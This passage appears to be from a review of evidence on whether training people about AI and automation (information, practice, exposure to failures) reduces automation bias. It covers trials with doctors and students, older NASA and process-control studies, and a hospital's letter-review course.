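*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* concludes that doctors need AI education to work effectively with a model. The trained doctors in its trial, in Pakistan, benefited greatly from using a model, while American doctors without such a course gained almost nothing from GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial. Training may not fully explain the difference, because doctors working without a model scored only 42.6% in Pakistan, compared with about 74% in the American trial. This left much more room for a model to improve scores in Pakistan. Only a trial that gives the same model to trained and untrained doctors could show what the course contributed.

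Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by practice. The students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Those whose first rankings were weakest improved most.

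Students in both of these groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues recommend following the case with a discussion led by a teacher, who could at least show the 26 students where they went wrong. Since every student heard the lecture, the results can't show whether more of them would have been misled without it.

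### Warnings about older automation

Researchers studied similar training long before language models. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

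The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of them, while students without it missed only 3%. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions about two-thirds of the time, and all but one student followed at least one.

These students had received an accurate warning, and they underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. An employer could therefore make staff sceptical of a tool and still find that they follow its mistakes, because scepticism doesn't make people check the gauges while they are busy with the joystick.

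Explicit training on automation bias did better. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that it reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing what the system didn't point out). Working in pairs reduced neither. If training on the letter tool had the same effect, consultants would approve fewer letters with wrong doses but just as many with a kidney test missing.

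### Experiencing a failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared warning people about an aid's failures with letting them experience some. The researchers trained 24 people to operate a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which no alarm sounded, while others were only told that this might happen.

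People who had experienced missed alarms relied less blindly on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But their distrust did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. They were no more careful about those than the other participants were, and made about as many commission errors.

The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a smaller effect on commission errors. Still, its result, like those of Becker and colleagues' search experiments, suggests that a course should include every important kind of failure.

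The timing of failures may also matter. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice did. Courses therefore have a reason to include realistic failures instead of letting new users begin with weeks of faultless output.

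*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the older research, concludes that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. The experiments by Skitka and colleagues and by Bahner and colleagues are compatible with that conclusion, since in each, training reduced one kind of error and left the other unchanged. Such a reduction may still be worth paying for, provided the employer doesn't treat the course as a substitute for other safeguards.

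### Information, practice and exposure to failures

The table sets out the main trials. Chiang and Yin's and Morrill and Noetel's experiments are not in it.

| Trial | People | Training | Compared with | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school students | Four-minute text | Short introduction | 49% against 56% of wrong answers accepted; 37% against 19% of correct ones rejected | Very small |
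| Clerc and colleagues | 116 school pupils | Two-hour workshop with practice | No workshop | 59% against 28% asked more after a poor prompt | No random assignment, and no false statements to find |
| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | 44 doctors | 20 hours for everyone | Sound against partly wrong advice | 84.9% against 73.3% | No untrained group |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 58 doctors | Language model training for everyone | Model against no model | 71.4% against 42.6% | No untrained group |
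| Hayden and colleagues | 185 medical students | Lecture, then a practice case | Same students before using AI | 65 improved, 26 got worse | No untrained group |
| Skitka and colleagues | People alone and in pairs | Training on automation bias | Other instructions | Fewer commission errors, no fewer omission errors | Older automation |
| Bahner and colleagues | 24 people | Experience of missed alarms | Information only | Fewer omission errors, no fewer commission errors | Small, older automation |

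Information is the cheapest kind of training, and its results are the most mixed. It helped in Chiang and Yin's and Morrill and Noetel's experiments, had no clear benefit in Puppart and Aru's, and did not stop students from following the flight aid's mistakes. A specific warning about where a system fails is probably worth giving because it costs almost nothing, but a general warning may mostly increase false alarms.

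Higher scores on a test of AI knowledge don't prove that training improves review either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one being trained. They scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 in the control group, with the largest gain in understanding data. There was no clear difference on the two items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence. The experiment was about persuasion, so it can't show whether participants would catch more errors, but it shows that a course can raise an overall literacy score without improving every skill the score covers.

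Practice looks more promising because the French pupils changed their behaviour as well as their knowledge. But their workshop also included an explanation of how language models work and lasted about 28 times as long as the Estonian students' reading. Its better results could come from the practice, the extra time or the easier measure of success. The trial also can't show how much the discussion of faulty answers contributed, since no group practised without it.

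Bahner and colleagues compared exposure to failures directly with information about the same failures, and theirs is the only trial in the table that compares two kinds of training in this way. In that respect, exposure to failures has the clearest support. However, the evidence comes from missed alarms in a simulation, and a missing sentence in a letter may be harder to notice than a gauge in the wrong position.

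For the hospital, this evidence favours a short explanation followed by practice on drafts with several kinds of planted error. That is a reasonable choice, but it is based on results from different tasks. None of these trials compared an untrained group with reviewers of generated text who had done such practice and been told which errors they had missed.

### Staff at work, and the months after a course

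The studies of doctors come closest to testing staff, but their participants worked on written cases under time limits, without real patients waiting. Qazi and colleagues' 2026 trial of warning signals, like their earlier trial, had no untrained group for comparison, since all 72 doctors had AI training.

A course may not help even experienced professionals. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants received training in prompt engineering and then faced a task beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants who used AI did worse on that task than those who worked without it, and the training did not prevent this. Prompting lessons teach people to get more out of a tool, which is a different skill from noticing when it is wrong.

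None of the training trials shows whether a benefit lasts. The Estonian students started their puzzles straight after reading, and the French pupils took their test after two days. Reviewers at work may forget what they learned or stop applying it after hundreds of sound drafts. Similarly, Anthropic's coding testers rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session.

Researchers can follow reviewers for longer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a study that followed university tutors for a three-month semester as they oversaw an AI assistant used by statistics students. The tutors read the assistant's conversations with students and gave feedback on how it should behave, and in the last weeks they used a redesigned screen. The study examined how the screen affected the tutors' work and how they felt about it, so it provides no evidence about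 training.

Whether a course is worthwhile can depend on how long its benefit lasts. The estimate for the hospital's half-day course, 1 hour and 20 minutes of training per faulty letter stopped, assumed that the improvement would last a year. If it lasted only three months, the figure would be more than five hours.
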